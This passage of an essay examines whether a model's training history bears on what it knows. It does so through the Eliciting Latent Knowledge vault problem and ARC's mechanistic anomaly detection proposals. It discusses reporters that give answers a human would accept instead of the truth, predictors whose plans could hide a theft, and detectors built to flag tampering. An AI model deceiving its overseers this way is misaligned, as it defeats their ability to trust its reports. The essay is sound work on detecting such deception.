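The full list mentions training only to require that the question be equally clear in the relevant training examples. The third feature requires a measure of error, but that measure need not have shaped the weights. This feature closely resembles Shea's condition for content, except that Shea requires history or design to give the system a task, whereas here someone only has to choose the measure. A duplicate predictor that arose by chance would have all these features as soon as someone installed it in the vault.

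Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to systems trained by gradient descent. This narrows the problem but gives no reason to think that an untrained duplicate of such a system would know less.

History matters much more to the questions the reporter is meant to answer. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims only for "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Many of these questions are about the past of things in the scene. If someone secretly replaces a chair with another chosen to look identical, the reporter must not answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If a tiny machine in Bob's brain makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, the reporter must not answer that he said so because he learned it in school. An honest reporter would likewise have to distinguish Davidson from Swampman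 if one of them walked past the camera. But these requirements concern the history of chairs and people, and they don't imply that the predictor needs a particular history of its own to know about them.

### One reporter for two predictors

Suppose that a historical account of knowledge is right, and that the vault's owner has two predictors with the same weights. Training produced one of them and chance produced the other. This leads to an argument against the whole project:

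1. A reporter's answer depends only on the predictor's weights, the input and the question.
2. So if the input and the question are the same, the reporter gives the same answer for both predictors.
3. The trained predictor knows that the diamond has gone, and the lucky one does not.
4. So if the answer is meant to tell us what the predictor knows, it is wrong about one of them.

The argument works if someone asks whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone. But the owner would usually ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, which is a question about the vault. If the diamond is gone, the right answer is "no", no matter which predictor is running.

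The reporter also meets the standard in the problem statement, which it fails only if the predictor knows a better answer than the one the reporter gives. The lucky predictor doesn't know anything, so it doesn't know a better answer than "no". The two predictors can't know opposite things about the same vault, because nobody can know something false. If one of them knows the answer, the reporter can give that answer for both, because a difference in history alone can't make the answer wrong about the vault.

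The argument is stronger when people want to know about the predictor itself. After a theft, investigators might ask whether the system knew that its plan would hide the robbery, or what a mistaken predictor believed. Two predictors can't know opposite things about the same vault, but they could have different false beliefs about it. On a historical account, no reporter given only weights and inputs could answer such questions correctly for every pair of duplicates.

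### Three ways out

The simplest response is to drop history and use "knows" for whatever has the features on the list. Some states that Goldman would exclude would then count as knowledge, such as what the woman learned about geography from a bad website. This would hardly matter to the vault's owner, who can use a correct answer whatever its source. The owner needs the correlation to be robust, because a state that has been right by luck could fail during a robbery. But developers can test its robustness by varying the scenes, and they would get the same results for both duplicates.

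Even if knowing doesn't depend on history, the reporter still has to take the predictor's surroundings into account. If the same predictor also ran in a vault that held a glass copy of the diamond, someone would have to tell the reporter which vault the predictor was in, as with the networks in the oil and water tanks.

Another response is to give the reporter the predictor's training record, so that it can give different answers for duplicates with different pasts. The record would have to include the training data and where it came from because, as forging and the models of parking fees and springs showed, different data can produce the same sequence of weights, and identical data can come from different things. The record would also be large, since saving a billion 16-bit weights at each of a million steps would take two million gigabytes.

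The reporter also seems unlikely to learn to use the record. If developers train it on scenes from the vault, the right answer in each scene is the same for both predictors, so the record wouldn't help reduce its error. The developers would have to add questions about what each predictor knows and label the answers themselves, which would first require choosing a theory of knowledge. A follower of Millikan would give a trained model and its copy the same label, but a strict follower of Dretske might not. The reporter would then learn to apply whichever theory the developers had chosen.

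The remaining option is to cover only models that training produces. A large lucky network is so unlikely that nobody has to plan for one. Most real duplicates are copies, which on Millikan's theory can inherit the original's functions. But ordinary training produced both the fees model and the spring model, so this restriction doesn't exclude them. Covering only models trained by gradient descent would exclude the language models that Gan and Isola improved by random changes, and an owner using one of those would still want an honest reporter.

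The restriction makes little difference to a reporter that sees only weights and inputs. The breaker can choose any predictor that training could produce, however unlikely. If the reporter works for that predictor, it will give the same answers for a duplicate that arose by chance. Dropping history is therefore the best choice for questions about the vault. The training record is useful for questions about the predictor's own past, which may not be answerable from the weights.

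### What "diamond" means

A historical theorist could object that the elm and beech problem returns here. If a state S in the predictor is high for both diamonds and glass copies, and history can't settle which it means, then it is unclear what the predictor knows and so what the reporter should say.

One can reply that the person asking the question has already settled what "diamond" means. The reporter has to use the predictor's states to work out whether a diamond is on the pedestal, and it can do that without assigning a single content to each state. Christiano and colleagues describe translation as combining two correspondences, one between the predictor's variables and reality and one between reality and people's variables. They admit they can't say precisely what these correspondences are, or why we should expect them to exist.

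Relying on historical content could even make the reporter worse. Suppose every training scene contained a real diamond, so that S means "diamond" on a historical account. If a robber leaves a glass copy, S will be high and will misrepresent the copy as a diamond. A reporter that passed on only this content would tell the owner the diamond was safe. But if another state, T, goes high when someone swaps the object on the pedestal, a reporter that combined S with T could answer that the diamond was gone. If none of the predictor's states distinguished the real diamond from the copy, the predictor would lack the information, and no fact about its past could supply it.

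This reply assumes that people's words have a definite meaning, which on a historical account comes from people's own past. The reply is therefore weaker when a human concept is vague. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, rather than a virus, causes flu. After ten guests at a party fall ill, these people ask a predictor that tracks viruses whether miasma was present. Ideally, the reporter would answer "yes" if the guests had caught flu and "no" if someone had poisoned them. But the researchers would not count a wrong answer as a clear failure, because miasma is too poorly defined.

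The reporter's answers raise a similar problem. During training, "yes" could mean that the diamond is there or that a person would think it is there. A theory that relies only on what training rewarded can't distinguish between these meanings, because both fit the training scenes. Millikan could appeal to the developers' purpose, which was to learn about the diamond. On that view, the human simulator's answer about the photograph is false. This describes the failure correctly but doesn't help anyone prevent it.

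### The normal reason for a prediction

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), based on explaining why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. Developers first collect scenes in which the diamond appears safe and is. They then try to explain how the predictor's calculations produce this appearance. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new scene, they check whether that explanation still applies.

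If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the robber chose a good fake. Normally it stays the same because the diamond's atoms are stable under small disturbances and so stay in place. That explanation would fail even if the replacement matched the diamond atom for atom, because the swap was a huge disturbance that someone had carefully planned to leave no trace. So this approach takes the diamond's history into account, as far as the predictor tracks it.

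It does not take the predictor's history into account. The Alignment Research Center contrasts two explanations of the predictor's outputs. One, which it calls teleological, is that training made the predictor match reality. The other is mechanistic and uses only the weights and the inputs. The Center relies on the mechanistic kind because "the weights screen off the training process". In terms of probabilities:

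*P(output | weights, input, training history) = P(output | weights, input)*

Once you know a model's weights and input, learning about its training doesn't help you predict its output. Eliciting latent knowledge needs only this fact to be true. But the fact doesn't refute historical accounts of content, which aren't about outputs.

The "normal reason" for a prediction resembles Millikan's Normal explanation, her general account of how something succeeded in the past. In both, certain cases are the standard, and a similar result is abnormal if it came about differently. But Millikan's cases are in the past and help to explain why the present item exists, whereas the Center's are scenes that developers choose and could collect after the predictor was finished. A lucky predictor could therefore have normal reasons for its predictions despite having no past.

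The verdict then depends on which scenes the developers choose. Some of them may contain tampering that nobody noticed, so the developers set a tolerance, ε, that is larger than the share of cases they think tampering could explain. Any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases might be the complete set of good reasons. The developers flag a new case if at least one such group fails to explain it. The shares in this table are invented:

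| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of the scenes | Flagged if ε is 0.2% | Flagged if ε is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | No | No |
| A guard turns a thief away | 2.5% | No | No |
| The vault's machinery stops a thief | 0.4% | No | Yes |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

With the larger tolerance, the developers would flag successful defences as well as tampering. The same could happen if none of the scenes they collected included an attempted robbery. Two teams that collected different scenes could therefore disagree about the same prediction from the same weights.

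The Alignment Research Center suggests using another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night or after a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, but after tampering they agree for another reason. Looking for the cause that the two sensors normally share could identify the diamond, rather than something earlier or later in the causal chain. The proposal tries to do this without relying on history. A similar question arose about whether a frog's cells represent flies or small dark things.

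A historical theorist could insist that the scenes be the ones that shaped the predictor's weights. The lucky predictor would then have no normal reasons, but this wouldn't make tampering any easier to detect.

Researchers have begun to test simpler methods of this kind. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that use features of language models' internal activity to flag cases that differ from those seen in training. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but the researchers thought high-stakes uses would need further advances.

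### Looking for explanations during training

The approach works only if someone can find the explanations. They may be as large as the model, and people may not be able to understand them. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives Paul Christiano's reasons for hoping that developers could find an explanation while training the model, with about as much effort as the training takes.

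Suppose developers find a model by trying weights at random, and an explanation takes no more bits to write down than the model. They can then find the explanation the same way, which should take no longer than finding the model did. Or suppose they improve the model through a series of small random changes. If each change to the model requires only an equally small change to the explanation, they can keep the explanation up to date. Gradient descent is more complicated to analyse, but Christiano thinks the argument could plausibly be extended to it.

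Some explanations are longer than the model, however. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. Christiano discusses gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. Gliders can explain a common regularity only if they often arise from random cells when the model runs. A search that examined as many random cells would therefore find them too. Christiano conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

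This is much less reassuring for a lucky model. Ben, in the earlier example, drew 24 weights, each +1 or −1, and got a good digit sorter on his first draw, but there are about 17 million possible 24-bit explanations. The conjecture can hold here only if it refers to the computation normally needed to find such a network. Ben could check every explanation in less than five hours at 1,000 a second. For a large language model that came about by chance, the search would be hopeless, and there would be no earlier versions of the model from which to build up an explanation gradually.

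Even so, the explanation might exist. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center until January 2025, describes a conjecture the plan depends on, that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself. Matolcsi finds this dubious. But if it is true, it should apply to lucky models too, because it is a mathematical fact that certain weights produce certain outputs from certain inputs. Only the chance drawing of those weights would have no explanation. If someone had trained a duplicate and found an explanation for it, the same explanation would work for the lucky model.

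History could still affect what a model knows by changing how hard the search is. Christiano considers the possibility that nobody could efficiently learn to distinguish safe actions from tampering, even with perfect labels. In that case, he writes, there is a deep sense in which the model doesn't "know" that it is tampering. If knowing depends on how easily someone could find the distinction, it also depends on what they have to work with. Someone with only the finished weights faces the same task for both duplicates, but saved versions from training might make the search much easier for the trained one. A history-free notion of knowing would have to consider only searches that start from the finished weights, so some trained models might count as knowing less than their developers could get them to report.

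The plan also seems to require a notion of what the model knows. In Matolcsi's example, a model uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A search for an explanation of both facts in terms of gravity could waste its whole budget on physics the model doesn't know. The Center answered that an explanation only has to include as much as the model knows, but Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise.

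In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to the Center proposed that the explanation should include whatever facts about the environment one needs to predict the model's error. This would work for a lucky model too, because it depends on how well the model performs now. But the reply also describes a plan to learn a single explanation during training, with about as many parameters as the network. Developers who followed that plan would rely on a model's history to find its explanation, even if the explanation didn't mention that history.

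### History as evidence

A model's training history can help us find out what it knows, even if that history isn't part of what it means to know something. Trott argues in *How a model got its weights* that researchers should study how models develop as well as what the finished models do. Language models tend to pass through similar stages in training. Their predictions first reflect how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, then longer and longer sequences.

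Trott and a colleague studied how small language models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared versions of each model saved during training and tracked its attention heads, components that draw information from other words. In one layer of a model with 14 million weights, two of the four heads began to attend to the word that settled the meaning at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings.

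This timing suggested that the heads helped the model do the task, but the heads and the ability might just have developed at the same time. So the researchers disabled the heads, and the model got worse at the task, more so than when they disabled randomly chosen heads. They used the training history to decide which heads to test, but the experiment gave better evidence of what the heads did. Disabling the same heads in a duplicate with no training history would have the same effect.

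Training history also helps an auditor judge how much a test shows, because the auditor can check whether the test cases were new to the model or whether it might have memorised them. For a similar reason, Christiano and colleagues want to train some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that it can't be sure what human evaluators can detect.

Current tools for reading a model's internal state, such as probes and the detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, use its activations. A trained model and a duplicate that got the same weights by chance have the same activations when they process the same text, so these tools would give the same output for both.
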